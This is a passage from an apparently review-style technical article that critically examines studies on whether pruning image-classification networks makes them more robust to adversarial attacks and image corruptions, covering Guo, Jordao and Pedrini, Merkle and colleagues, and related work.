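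The way the proof lowers the bound makes this problem worse. In the proof sketch, $1 - \eta$ comes from the chance that at least one unit in the last hidden layer remains active. The bound falls because random deletion might switch off the whole layer. If that happens, the network's sensitivity is zero, but because the theorem ignores bias terms, every class score is also zero, so the network has no margin and can't classify anything.

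This event is also extremely unlikely at ordinary levels of pruning. LeNet-300-100, one of the networks that Guo and colleagues tested, has 30,000 connections between its two hidden layers. In the sketch, the last hidden layer is guaranteed to switch off only when every connection into it is either deleted or comes from an inactive unit. Even if half the units in the first hidden layer are inactive, the other 15,000 connections must all be deleted. With 90% random deletion, the probability of this is $0.9^{15{,}000}$, or about $10^{-686}$. The guaranteed reduction in sensitivity is therefore too small to explain a visible gain in robustness.

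The theorem also describes a different procedure from the one in the experiments. It assumes random masks and fixed surviving weights, whereas Guo and colleagues pruned by magnitude and retrained the surviving weights after every round. Retraining can raise or lower $c$.

*Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, the later study of reinforcement learning, proves its result more directly. It bounds sensitivity by the product of the layers' weight sizes, under a chosen measure of size. Deleting a weight can only reduce that measure, so the argument covers magnitude pruning as well as random deletion. But the bound can be loose, according to the study. Magnitude pruning also reduces $\|W\|_F$ less than any other way of deleting the same number of weights, because it deletes the smallest ones. In the four-weight example, it reduces the sum of squared weights from 12 to 9, while keeping one of the small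 weights instead of the large one would reduce it to 1.

*Achieving Adversarial Robustness via Sparsity* (2020), a follow-up to Guo's theory, concludes more cautiously that a network whose weights are closer to zero may be more robust than others with the same structure. The objection about the margin applies here too, because shrinking the output weights moves them closer to zero without changing any prediction. The claim that pruning makes deep networks more robust therefore depends on the experiments.

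### Sixteen rounds of pruning and retraining

Guo and colleagues trained ten dense parents of each of four kinds, all on clean images.

| Network | Dataset | Hidden and output layers | Average clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100 | MNIST | 3 fully connected | 98.20% |
| LeNet-5 | MNIST | 2 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 99.11% |
| VGG-like network | CIFAR-10 | 12 convolutional, 2 fully connected | 93.01% |
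| ResNet-32 | CIFAR-10 | 31 convolutional, 1 fully connected | 92.89% |

They pruned these networks with the same procedure as the linear classifiers, repeatedly removing a third of the remaining weights by magnitude and retraining the rest. They pruned each layer equally, but left the first and last layers of the CIFAR-10 networks dense to protect clean accuracy. They compared the pruned networks with their dense parents, attacking both with full access to their weights. Because they used ten parents, the result is unlikely to have come from one lucky starting point.

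Guo and colleagues used four attacks. The $L_\infty$ attacks were FGSM and randomized FGSM, both with a budget of 0.1. The randomized version takes a small random step before the gradient step, which helps when the gradient at the original image is misleading. The $L_2$ attacks were DeepFool and Carlini–Wagner. The main charts show the results for FGSM and DeepFool, and a supplement contains the other two.

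In all four kinds of network, accuracy under FGSM and the average DeepFool distance both rose as pruning continued, then fell after sparsity passed a threshold that differed between networks. The linear classifiers, by contrast, gained robustness in $L_\infty$ but not in $L_2$. On MNIST, the dense LeNet-300-100 networks averaged 28.6% accuracy under FGSM, and the dense LeNet-5 networks 73.9%. Both figures could have risen or fallen with pruning, so a floor effect can't have hidden or created the trend.

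Guo and colleagues found a similar rise and fall in accuracy under attack when they used a training penalty, without pruning, to make more of a network's units inactive. In LeNet-300-100, raising the share of inactive units from 45% to 76% increased accuracy under FGSM from 28.6% to 39.9%, but raising it to 95% reduced accuracy to 21.0%.

Guo and colleagues also computed CLEVER scores for the MNIST networks. CLEVER samples gradients around an image to estimate the local Lipschitz constant, then divides the margin by it. The score therefore accounts for the margin, which Theorem 3.3 leaves out, and doesn't depend on any particular attack succeeding. But it only estimates the distance within which a network is safe. As *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018) points out, it is not a certificate, which would prove that no adversarial example lies closer. Because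 CLEVER relies on gradients, a network with misleadingly flat gradients could also score too well.

The $L_2$ results for ResNet-32 need more caution than the others. Guo and colleagues mention that these networks resisted some DeepFool examples, and that the attack's second and later steps made little sense in those cases. DeepFool can change an image by any amount, and there is always some image that the network labels differently, so a failure means that the attack didn't find one. Poor gradients are one possible reason, and if pruning made them worse, the measured distance could rise without any gain in robustness.

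The $L_\infty$ evidence has a related weakness, since both attacks take only one gradient step. Adding an iterative attack at the same budget might not have helped on CIFAR-10. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.1 is about 25/255, three times the usual 8/255. The ordinary CIFAR-10 networks of Mądry and colleagues kept less than 5% accuracy under PGD even at 8/255. PGD at 0.1 would probably have left nothing to compare, so an informative test would have needed much smaller budgets.

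The more recent *Domain-Aware Pruning* (2026) does include PGD. It introduces a method for training a sparse network to recognize images in unfamiliar styles, and compares a network with 80% of its weights removed to an ordinarily trained dense one under FGSM and PGD, each at five strengths. The sparse network was more robust at nearly every strength on both image collections. The paper suggests that removing parameters leaves a smoother loss surface with fewer directions for an attacker to exploit, which resembles Guo's argument about sensitivity. However, the two networks were also trained differently, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing weights.

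Retraining poses a similar problem for Guo's own comparison. The most heavily pruned networks had 16 more periods of training than the dense networks they were pruned from. The dense MNIST networks had trained for 50,000 steps, until their training loss stopped falling, so they are less likely to have been undertrained. However, the study includes no dense network with the same extra training.

### How much pruning is too much

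At high sparsity, robustness often began to collapse before clean accuracy fell, especially for the $L_2$ distance. A pruned network could therefore lose much of its robustness while still matching its parent's accuracy on ordinary test images. Guo and colleagues warn against such "over-pruning" and recommend measuring robustness as well as clean accuracy during pruning.

Guo and colleagues also downloaded two very sparse MNIST networks and their dense counterparts from an earlier pruning project by two of the same researchers. The sparse LeNet-300-100 has a compression rate of 56, and the sparse LeNet-5 has a rate of 108.

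| Network | Sparsity | Accuracy under FGSM | Average DeepFool distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet-300-100, dense | 0% | 26.6% | 1.390 |
| LeNet-300-100, sparse | 98.21% | 38.2% | 1.106 |
| LeNet-5, dense | 0% | 78.9% | 2.723 |
| LeNet-5, sparse | 99.07% | 67.9% | 1.738 |

The sparse LeNet-5 is less robust than its parent on both measures. Its accuracy under FGSM is 11 points lower, and DeepFool can fool it with a 36% smaller change to the input. The sparse LeNet-300-100 is almost 12 points more accurate than its parent under FGSM, but DeepFool can fool it with a 20% smaller change. These figures are less reliable than the trends across ten parents because they come from only one pair of networks for each architecture.

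The mixed result for LeNet-300-100 could be real, as in the four-weight example, where pruning weakened an attacker who shifts every input a little but not one who concentrates on the large weights. Alternatively, FGSM's single step may have become less effective against the sparse network while adversarial examples remained just as close to the original inputs. An iterative $L_\infty$ attack could distinguish the two explanations. The network would have appeared more robust in a study that used only FGSM and less robust in one that used only DeepFool.

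The collapse partly explains the conflict with Luyu Wang's group, who kept the smallest network that had preserved its clean accuracy. Guo's results suggest that robustness may already have fallen sharply by that point. Both studies found that extreme sparsity made small convolutional networks less robust. At the same FGSM budget of 0.1, Wang's convolutional MNIST network lost 23 points after 98% pruning, and Guo's convolutional LeNet-5 lost 11 after 99%. Pavlitska and colleagues also regard the late collapse as consistent with the earlier finding.

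The two groups' pruning methods may have widened the gap. Luyu Wang's group removed the weights from their MNIST network in one step, while Guo and colleagues pruned over many rounds. Han and colleagues had found that repeated pruning could compress AlexNet nearly twice as far as a single round before accuracy fell. A sparsity that is moderate for a gradually pruned network might therefore be excessive for one pruned all at once.

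The results of Gui and colleagues could be the second half of the same curve, since they start at 90% sparsity and include no dense parent for comparison.

Excessive sparsity less convincingly explains the CIFAR-10 result from Luyu Wang's group, which removed only 60% of the network's parameters. However, the group removed whole filters, while Guo and colleagues tested only the removal of individual weights. *Understanding Fault Tolerance of Adversarially Robust Pruned Models* (2026) still describes the literature as contradictory, and attributes the disagreement to differences in what researchers remove, when they remove it, how they choose it and whether they train adversarially.

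### Objections from the reviewers

Guo's paper appeared at NIPS 2018, the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS, which published three anonymous reviews of it. The first reviewer had no major objections, but the second leaned towards rejection and raised the most serious doubts about the link between the theory and the experiments.

That reviewer pointed out that robustness in the charts dropped dramatically after a threshold, and wondered whether the proof was correct. The theorem's bound on sensitivity keeps falling all the way to complete sparsity, so it doesn't predict the drop. But the drop doesn't contradict the theorem, because the theorem bounds only sensitivity, and a network with no weights is insensitive to its input but also unable to classify it. The drop is better evidence that the theorem omits something essential than that the proof is wrong.

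The reviewer also complained that the experiments didn't show the bounds, and that the proof for deep networks ignored pooling, which merges neighbouring values and is used in LeNet-5. The published paper states that the analysis extends directly to convolutions, pooling and skip connections, but it cites another paper instead of giving the details. Another complaint was that the linear theorems assume equally common classes. This matters little for these experiments, because the classes are equal in size in CIFAR-10 and nearly equal in MNIST.

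The same reviewer objected that the paper conflicted with workshop papers on pruning from earlier that year and did not explain why. The workshop papers also disagreed with each other, since Siyue Wang's group had reported a benefit and Luyu Wang's group had reported harm. The NIPS proceedings version calls their opposite conclusions surprising but still doesn't explain them. The warning about over-pruning might explain the disagreement, but Guo and colleagues never connect it to the earlier results.

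The third NIPS reviewer found the experiments sufficient, but asked whether the conclusion would extend to other attacks, including BIM, the iterative form of FGSM. The reviewer also asked for $L_\infty$ results at other budgets, to check that the benefit held under larger perturbations. Guo and colleagues sent a reply, which the reviewer said clarified some details, but the score stayed the same. The paper's NIPS page includes the reviews and the supplement but not the reply. The published version still uses a single budget of 0.1 for the $L_\infty$ attacks, and its four attacks do not include BIM or PGD.

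## Jordao and Pedrini, 2021: removing filters and layers, then retraining on clean images

Guo and colleagues pruned individual weights. In *On the Effect of Pruning on Adversarial Robustness*, Jordao and Pedrini (2021) removed whole filters, whole layers or both, and also reported a gain in robustness. They too used a single-step attack at one budget, but chose the usual 8/255 instead of 0.1.

Jordao and Pedrini suspected that networks are easy to fool because they have too much capacity, whereas Luyu Wang's group had suspected that pruning leaves them with too little. Earlier researchers had found that stopping a network's computation at an early layer made it more robust, and Jordao and Pedrini hoped that pruning would have a similar effect. They wanted a pruned network to be more accurate than the unpruned original on altered images and about as accurate on clean ones.

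Jordao and Pedrini scored every filter or layer, removed the lowest-scoring ones and retrained the remaining network on clean images. In most experiments they did this once, using scores from partial least squares, a statistical technique for relating measurements to outcomes. On CIFAR-10 they pruned a ResNet56, a MobileNetV2 and a VGG16, and retrained each for 200 epochs. On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, they pruned a ResNet50 and retrained it for 12 epochs. They removed layers only from networks with skip connections, which carry a signal around the missing layers, so they removed only filters from VGG16.

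The pruning was light. ResNet56 lost 10% of its filters, whereas *Lost in Pruning* (Liebenwein, Baykal and colleagues, 2021) cites a method that removes 84% of filters from the same kind of network without hurting clean accuracy.

Jordao and Pedrini tested each network with FGSM, with a black square over the centre of the image, and with corruptions such as blur and altered contrast at their highest severity. They describe all three as adversarial attacks, but only FGSM uses the network's gradients. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the unpruned network to the pruned one.

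| Network | Removed | FGSM | Occlusion | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56 | Filters | +3.68 | +2.76 | +1.58 | +0.60 |
| ResNet56 | Layers | +3.20 | +1.06 | +1.05 | +0.84 |
| ResNet56 | Both | +0.36 | +4.62 | −4.13 | −0.60 |
| MobileNetV2 | Filters | +0.64 | +3.35 | −0.60 | +0.37 |
| MobileNetV2 | Layers | +1.44 | +2.12 | −0.49 | +0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | Both | +1.05 | +2.56 | +0.07 | +0.17 |
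| VGG16 | Filters | −2.21 | +4.86 | −1.00 | +0.89 |

Accuracy under FGSM rose in six of the seven comparisons, but from a low level. Filter pruning raised ResNet56 from 21.60% to 25.28%, so the pruned network still misclassified about three quarters of the attacked images. MobileNetV2 rose from 24.21% to 24.84%, which is about 63 more images classified correctly out of 10,000. The tables give one figure per network and no measure of variation between training runs, so a gain that small could easily be chance. The ResNet56 gain is less likely to be chance, and it's too large to come from the 0.60-point rise in clean accuracy alone.

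VGG16 became less robust to FGSM even though its clean accuracy improved. The paper's summary figure hides this, because it averages all four columns, including clean accuracy. For VGG16 the average is +0.63. Leaving out clean accuracy gives

$$\frac{-2.21 + 4.86 - 1.00}{3} = +0.55$$

which is positive only because of the occlusion test. For ResNet56 with filters removed, the same correction raises the average from 2.15 to 2.67, so including clean accuracy doesn't always flatter pruning.

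Jordao and Pedrini observe that the average gain is largest for ResNet56 (56 layers), smaller for MobileNetV2 (51) and smallest for VGG16 (16). They infer that pruning helps deeper, more over-parameterized networks more. Three networks of different designs are weak evidence for a trend, and depth is a poor measure of how many parameters a network can lose. Liebenwein's group removed 98% of a VGG16's weights before its clean accuracy suffered, and they cite 89% for ResNet56. By that measure VGG16 was more over-parameterized, yet it was the one that FGSM hurt more after pruning.

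The paper also presents its layer-pruning results as the opposite of Xie and Yuille's earlier finding that adversarial training needs very deep networks. The two results are compatible, because a shallower network slightly outperforming the unpruned original at about 25% accuracy is little evidence of the depth needed for high accuracy under attack.

Jordao and Pedrini also pruned networks over several rounds and compared each network's clean accuracy with its accuracy on altered images. The correlation never exceeded 0.31, which supports Guo's advice to measure robustness separately. But *Robustness to distribution shifts of compressed networks for edge devices* (2024) points out that Jordao and Pedrini didn't study how robustness depends on the amount of pruning. Guo's curve of robustness against pruning rose and then collapsed, and a network that has lost a tenth of its filters would probably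 be near the start of such a curve.

### Five ways of choosing filters

Jordao and Pedrini repeated the ResNet56 filter experiment with four other rules for choosing which filters to remove. The changes are again in percentage points.

| Criterion | FGSM | Occlusion | Corruptions | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1-norm | +3.75 | −0.80 | +1.64 | +0.38 |
| ExpectedABS | +4.29 | −0.09 | +0.96 | +0.51 |
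| HRank | +3.18 | +2.92 | +0.93 | +0.39 |
| KL divergence | +3.00 | +0.73 | +0.82 | +0.34 |
| Partial least squares | +3.68 | +2.76 | +1.58 | +0.60 |

Luyu Wang's group pruned filters with almost the same ℓ1-norm rule, so the rule can't explain why the two studies disagree about FGSM. The amount of pruning is a more likely explanation, since Wang's network lost 60% of its parameters. But the networks also differed, and neither study varied the amount of pruning alone.

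All five pruning rules raised accuracy under FGSM by three to just over four points. This is weaker evidence than five separate replications, because the gains all appear to be measured from one trained ResNet56. If that network was unusually weak under FGSM, all five pruned versions would seem robust by comparison. The pruned versions also got 200 epochs of retraining, which the dense network didn't. If retraining caused most of the improvement, we'd expect such different rules to produce similar gains, as they did.

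Jordao and Pedrini preferred partial least squares because it had the best average. It came third under FGSM alone, and most of its lead over the ℓ1-norm came from the black square.

### Adversarial images made on another network

Jordao and Pedrini also made FGSM images on one network and tested them on another. In the next table, the rows show the network they used to make the images, the columns show the network they attacked, and the entries are accuracy in percent.

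| Images made on | ResNet56, dense | ResNet56, pruned | MobileNetV2, dense | MobileNetV2, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet56, dense | 21.60 | 32.73 | 52.55 | 53.25 |
| ResNet56, pruned | 33.91 | 25.28 | 53.67 | 53.68 |
| MobileNetV2, dense | 70.28 | 70.25 | 24.21 | 27.17 |
| MobileNetV2, pruned | 69.69 | 70.01 | 28.29 | 24.84 |

The pruned ResNet56 had 32.73% accuracy on adversarial images generated from its dense parent, about seven points more than on images generated from itself. The paper treats this as further evidence that pruning protects a network, but the reverse attack suggests otherwise, because the dense network had slightly higher accuracy, 33.91%, on images generated from the pruned one. The two MobileNetV2 networks show the same pattern. An attack is less effective on a network other than the one it was built on, whichever of them has fewer filters.

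The fairest comparison in this table uses images made on a different architecture, because those images were not designed to fool either the dense network or its pruned version. On them, pruning made almost no difference, with the pruned networks scoring between 0.03 points lower and 0.70 points higher than the dense networks they came from.

Zhao, Shumailov and colleagues (2018), in *To Compress or Not to Compress*, studied transfer in more detail. They used a LeNet5 on MNIST and a small convolutional network called CifarNet on CIFAR-10. They pruned individual weights with a method that lets deleted weights return if they grow large again, and retrained at each density for 350 epochs on MNIST or 300 on CIFAR-10. They then attacked each pruned network directly and with images made on its dense parent, and attacked the parent with images made on the pruned network.

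Their attacks were DeepFool and two iterative versions of the fast gradient attack, including IFGSM. They chose these attacks because the resulting images transfer poorly between networks, which makes any transfer more convincing. Only 7% of DeepFool images transferred between two separately trained LeNet5 networks, compared with 60% between two CifarNets.

After light pruning, adversarial images made on either the dense or the pruned network still fooled the other. Images from the dense network were least effective against networks pruned to the "preferred density", the smallest number of weights that still gives the dense network's clean accuracy, but even there the protection was marginal. Images made on extremely sparse networks no longer fooled the dense network, but those networks had also lost much of their clean accuracy. One sentence in the paper's conclusion contradicts its results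 section and summary by stating that attacks from heavily pruned networks do work on the dense network.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that the transfer occurs because pruning largely preserves the features a network has learned. Liebenwein and colleagues found independent evidence for this. They added random noise to test images and checked how often two networks gave the same label. Pruned ResNet20s agreed with the dense network they came from more often than a separately trained ResNet20 did, although agreement fell with more pruning. The researchers also identified the tenth of an image's pixels that mattered most to the dense network. The pruned networks could make confident predictions from those pixels alone, but the separately trained network could not.

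A company that publishes a dense model and ships a pruned copy therefore shouldn't expect much protection from the difference between them. Vora et al. likewise found only comparable robustness in this situation. An attacker who buys a device containing a pruned network may also be able to use that network to attack the hidden original.

### Corrupted images and worst-case changes

Two of Jordao and Pedrini's three tests on CIFAR-10, and their whole comparison with other defences on ImageNet, used changes that nobody had designed to fool the network. If $C$ is a fixed set of corruptions and $f$ is the classifier, then

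$$\text{corruption accuracy} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{c \in C} \Pr\big[f(c(x)) = y\big]$$

$$\text{robust accuracy} = \Pr\big[f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \|\delta\| \le \epsilon\big]$$

Corruption accuracy is an average over changes chosen in advance. Robust accuracy counts an image as wrong if any change within the attacker's budget causes a misclassification. A corruption such as heavy blur can also alter an image far more than that budget allows, so neither score sets a limit on the other.

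In the linear classifier from Guo's theory, noise that moves each input up or down by $\epsilon$ at random typically changes the classifier's sum by about $\epsilon\|w\|_2$, while the worst-case change is $\epsilon\|w\|_1$. With equal weights on the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, the worst case is about 55 times larger. In the earlier four-weight example, pruning made the classifier harder to attack in $L_\infty$ but a little more sensitive to random noise, because it slightly reduced the $L_2$ distance.

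Mitra, Schwalbe and Klein (2024), in *Investigating Calibration and Corruption Robustness of Post-hoc Pruned Perception CNNs*, make the same distinction and note that robustness to attacks need not extend to natural corruptions. Robustness to natural corruptions does not necessarily extend to attacks either.

In their ImageNet comparison, Jordao and Pedrini measure robustness as accuracy on ImageNet-C, a set of corrupted ImageNet pictures. Removing filters from ResNet50 raised accuracy by 1.14 points on corrupted images and 3.15 on clean ones. Removing layers raised it by 1.20 and 3.03. The paper averages the two scores and ranks pruning behind only one of five competing methods, an augmentation scheme based on shape and texture that gained 7.50 points on corrupted images and 0.50 on clean ones. On corrupted images alone, pruning also falls behind Cutout (+1.39) and CutMix (+1.71), which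 hide or replace patches of the training images. The competitors' figures come from two other papers, so the ranking is rough.

A three-point gain in clean accuracy from deleting filters is surprisingly large. It suggests that the dense ResNet50 could have improved with more training, in which case the 12 epochs of retraining may account for the gains on both clean and corrupted images. Accuracy rose less on corrupted images than on clean ones, so the gap between the two accuracies widened by about two points.

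### Pruned networks under shifted data

Liebenwein and colleagues tried to measure something close to that gap. They repeatedly pruned networks, retraining them on the full original training schedule each time. They define prune potential as how much of a network they could remove before its error rose by more than half a percentage point. They computed it separately for clean images and for each kind of corruption at the middle of five severity levels. The next table gives prune potential in percent, with the corruption results averaged.

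| Network | Pruning by magnitude | Clean images | Corrupted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 84.9 | 66.7 |
| ResNet20, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 65.0 | 55.3 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0 | 80.9 |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 85.4 | 66.3 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 98.0 | 95.7 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | Filters | 86.2 | 75.7 |
| ResNet18, ImageNet | Weights | 85.8 | 63.6 |
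| ResNet18, ImageNet | Filters | 13.7 | 13.5 |

In most cases, a network pruned as far as clean accuracy allowed would have lost accuracy on corrupted images. Some cases were much worse than the average. For ResNet20 under several kinds of random noise, the prune potential was close to zero, so almost any pruning reduced accuracy. JPEG compression made little difference. The pruned networks had received far more training than the unpruned ones, so a lack of training can't explain their lower accuracy.

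Liebenwein and colleagues also compared how much accuracy pruned and dense ResNet20s lost when tested on corrupted rather than clean images. Weight-pruned networks lost up to about two points more than dense ones, and filter-pruned networks up to about three points more. The gap tended to grow as more of the network was removed. The researchers advise against pruning at all if a network's data may change unexpectedly. Adding some of the corruptions to the training images recovered much of the lost prune potential, though not for every corruption held back for testing.

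These results don't contradict Jordao and Pedrini's gain for ResNet56. On average, ResNet20 could lose 55% of its filters before corruption accuracy suffered noticeably, and Jordao and Pedrini removed only 10%. Their other results fit the warning quite well. In five of their seven CIFAR-10 comparisons, the pruned network did worse than its parent on corrupted images relative to clean ones, and in four of them its absolute accuracy on corrupted images also fell.

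Da Silva, Pereira and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Compression Techniques on the Robustness of CNNs*, reported gains from much heavier pruning. They took a ResNet-50, a VGG-19 and a MobileNetV2 trained on ImageNet, adapted them to CIFAR-10 and the hundred-class CIFAR-100, and gradually removed half the weights during further training. They scored errors on corrupted images relative to the dense network, which gets 100, so lower is better. The pruned networks averaged 88.0 on CIFAR-10 and 98.0 on CIFAR-100. Their average clean accuracy also rose, by three points on CIFAR-10 and one point on CIFAR-100. However, the pruned MobileNetV2 did worse than its dense version on corrupted CIFAR-10 images, scoring 105.1.

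Another result in the same study makes it doubtful that removing weights caused the improvement. Da Silva and colleagues also trained networks to tolerate lower numerical precision, without pruning them. These networks scored 88.1 on CIFAR-10 and 94.6 on CIFAR-100, at least as good as the pruned networks. Grouping the weights into 16 shared values and then retraining gave 89.6 and 96.5. Reducing precision without further training made the networks worse, at 105.5 and 109.0. The most obvious thing the successful methods had in common is further training.

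*Dynamic Sparse Training versus Dense Training* (2024) avoids this problem by studying networks that are sparse during training, so no dense network is pruned and then retrained. It reports that these networks can consistently outperform densely trained ones on corrupted images and videos at sparsities between 10% and 50%. Moderate sparsity by itself may therefore help with corruptions, but this procedure differs from pruning a trained network, and corruptions don't test robustness to attacks.

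## Merkle and colleagues, 2021: retrained networks tested with PGD

Neither Guo's group nor Jordao and Pedrini used PGD to attack the networks they had pruned and retrained. In *Pruning in the Face of Adversaries*, Merkle, Samsinger and Schöttle (2021) retrained pruned networks, attacked them with PGD, and compared each one with the dense network it was pruned from. Pavlitska and colleagues do not cite this study in their 2023 review, although it has the combination of retraining and PGD that they found missing.

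Merkle's group trained four networks on clean images: a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST, a VGG11-like network and a ResNet8 on CIFAR-10, and a ResNet18 on Imagenette, a set of photographs in ten classes. They trained each network until it stopped improving, then removed half of the remaining weights and retrained the rest from their current values. They pruned and retrained six times, reaching a compression rate of 64.

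They removed individual weights, whole filters, or kernels (the small grids of weights that a filter applies to each input channel). They chose what to remove by magnitude across the whole network, by magnitude within each layer, or at random, which makes nine pruning methods. They ran every experiment with five random seeds and reported the averages.

Merkle and colleagues used PGD for $L_\infty$, Carlini–Wagner for $L_2$ and Brendel–Bethge for $L_0$, and computed every attack on the network under test. The Brendel–Bethge attack starts from an image of a different class and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. They ran each attack at four budgets and set the largest so that it fooled the dense network on more than half of the images without reducing its accuracy to zero.

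The most detailed results are for ResNet18 with individual weights removed by magnitude across the whole network. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test | Dense | Rate 2 | Rate 4 | Rate 8 | Rate 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 85.57 | 86.21 | 86.58 | 86.82 | 86.01 |
| PGD, 0.125/255 | 74.61 | 75.00 | 75.23 | 74.61 | 72.19 |
| PGD, 0.25/255 | 68.52 | 69.53 | 69.53 | 67.89 | 62.66 |
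| PGD, 0.5/255 | 55.23 | 56.88 | 56.25 | 52.42 | 42.81 |
| PGD, 1/255 | 34.77 | 37.73 | 34.69 | 25.78 | 15.78 |

At the largest budget, robust accuracy rose slightly when half the weights were removed, returned to the dense network's level at a rate of 4 (75% sparsity), and then fell steeply. Guo and colleagues had found the same rise and collapse with weaker attacks, so the pattern did not result from leaving out PGD, but the benefit ended early here.

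Measuring only clean accuracy would not have revealed the collapse. Clean accuracy was highest at a compression rate of 8, where the network had already lost nine points under PGD. At a rate of 16, the network still classified clean images slightly better than the unpruned network did, but its accuracy under PGD had more than halved. These results fit the explanation that over-pruning caused much of the harm Luyu Wang's group reported.

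### The size of the gain

Merkle and colleagues report a gain of 2.50 points at a compression rate of 2, but the two accuracies they print differ by 2.96. The smaller figure is probably right. They attacked ResNet18 on 256 images in each of five runs, so every average accuracy must be a whole number divided by 1,280. Two of their $L_0$ accuracies, 33.19% and 26.44%, also disagree with the changes printed beside them, and neither is a possible average. The printed changes imply accuracies of 33.91% and 26.33%, which are both possible. If the PGD accuracy contains the same kind of typing error, its true value is 37.27%.

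Either way the gain is small. Pruning half the weights saved, on average, six to eight more images out of the 256 in each run. If all 1,280 attempts were independent, the standard error would be about 1.3 points for each average and 1.9 for the difference between them. That is only a rough guide, because the runs probably shared the same images and each pruned network came from one of the dense ones. Still, a gain of 2.5 points could easily be chance, while the losses of 9 and 19 points at higher pruning rates are too large to be chance.

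The three smaller budgets also show gains at a compression rate of 2, but these results come from the same networks and images, so they add little independent support. Better support comes from tests of the other three architectures on 1,000 images each, where the researchers report the same favourable combinations of size and robustness at mild compression rates.

Merkle's group trained a separate set of five dense ResNet18s for each pruning method, and the average clean accuracy of these sets ranged from 84.43% to 86.31% before any pruning. Pruning half the weights raised clean accuracy in eight of the nine sets. Two of those eight used random pruning, so the additional training may have caused some of the improvement.

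### Carlini–Wagner and filter pruning

The Carlini–Wagner results look different. ResNet18 again became less robust at high compression rates when individual weights were removed. But networks pruned by whole filters were consistently more robust than the others in $L_2$, and at high rates some were more robust than their dense parents. Choosing filters by magnitude worked better than choosing them at random for moderate pruning, but not for heavy pruning, where random choice was better.

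Those networks had lost a good deal of clean accuracy. At a compression rate of 32, random filter pruning had lowered it from 86.31% to 75.44%, and global magnitude pruning from 85.37% to 50.76%. Heavy pruning of any kind also made the networks considerably easier to attack with PGD, which is unsurprising given how much accuracy they had lost.

Guo's linear theory predicts the reverse, with sparsity improving robustness in $L_\infty$ but not in $L_2$. A linear classifier could become more robust in $L_2$ and less robust in $L_\infty$ if pruning spread its weight more evenly over the pixels. A more even spread should also make the classifier harder to fool by changing only a few pixels, but robustness to $L_0$ attacks fell in the same way as robustness to PGD.

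The Carlini–Wagner attack may simply have worked less well on filter-pruned networks. Merkle's group gave it plenty of time, with up to 5,000 steps in each of nine rounds, but the budgets give some cause for concern. They run from 10 to 25. If they use the same 0-to-1 pixel scale as the PGD budgets, changing every value in a 224 × 224 colour image by 1/255 produces an $L_2$ distance of only

$$\frac{\sqrt{224 \times 224 \times 3}}{255} \approx 1.5$$

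PGD reduced the dense network's accuracy to 34.77% with changes of this size, while Carlini–Wagner left it at 61.88% with a budget of 10. On that reading, Carlini–Wagner missed many adversarial examples that PGD found. If the $L_2$ budgets use a 0-to-255 scale instead, the two results don't conflict. Merkle and colleagues call the $L_2$ result intriguing and ask for further research, which seems warranted.

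They also offer an intuition for why mild pruning might help. Earlier researchers had suggested that adversarial examples exploit "blind spots", regions of the input space that the training data barely cover. Merkle's group propose that the least important parts of a network disproportionately affect its behaviour in those regions, so pruning them first removes more of the vulnerability than of the useful function.

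If they are right, removing small weights should improve robustness more than removing random ones, at least at low rates. The filter results in $L_2$ fit this prediction, but their measurements are the most doubtful. The study does not measure how small weights affect behaviour in sparsely covered regions, so the idea remains a conjecture.

### Gradient masking after pruning

Merkle and colleagues used only gradient-based attacks because, they write, gradient masking "is not an issue in the pruning setting". They do not test this claim or argue for it. They probably reasoned that pruning only sets weights to zero and adds none of the random or non-differentiable components that block gradients in some defences.

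But an ordinary differentiable network can also have masked gradients. Siyue Wang's group masked a network's gradients simply by making it more confident. Retraining can have the same effect, and Merkle's group retrained after every halving. Poor gradients may also have contributed to the resistance of Guo's ResNet-32 networks to some DeepFool examples.

Some of the study's own results suggest that PGD was working properly. Accuracy under PGD fell steadily as the budget grew, as it should. The Brendel–Bethge attack also uses gradients, but it takes them at the decision boundary, so flat gradients around the original image should affect it less. With global weight pruning, its results were similar to PGD's, with gains of 0.8 to 3.4 points at a rate of 2 and losses of 6 to 23 points at a rate of 16.

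Gradient masking could explain the harm at high compression rates only if the dense networks masked their gradients more than the pruned ones did. It could more easily explain the small gain at a compression rate of 2. Running a gradient-free attack on the dense network and the lightly pruned one would have been a useful check.

PGD was also slightly weaker than it could have been. It started from a random point and took 40 steps, each about a thirtieth of the budget. A pixel could therefore change by at most 1.33 times the budget, but moving from one limit to the other takes twice the budget. Roughly a third of the pixels could have started too far from the opposite limit to reach it. This applied equally to dense and pruned networks, so it probably matters little for the comparison.

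### Grouped kernel pruning

In a larger comparison published at NeurIPS in 2023, *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning*, Zhong, You and colleagues tested more than ten structured pruning methods, most of them without adversarial training. They pruned the same dense networks with each method, retrained most of the pruned networks for about 300 epochs on CIFAR-10, and attacked them with FGSM and PGD. In the title, they promise "free adversarial robustness" from their new method, SR-GKP.

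SR-GKP removes units smaller than a filter. It divides a layer's filters into equal groups and removes the kernels for the same input channels from every filter in a group. The remaining kernels still form a smaller dense layer.

The method favours smooth kernels, in which neighbouring weights have similar values. Earlier research had linked smooth kernels to robustness, because they respond less to the fine, rapidly varying detail in an image, which an attacker can easily alter. SR-GKP first distributes filters so that every group has a similar mix of smooth and rough ones. It then searches for a set of kernels to keep, ranking each candidate set by

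$$\alpha\, r_{\text{distance}} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{smooth}}$$

where $r_{\text{distance}}$ is its rank for keeping a varied and representative set of kernels, $r_{\text{smooth}}$ is its rank for smoothness, and $\alpha$ sets the balance.

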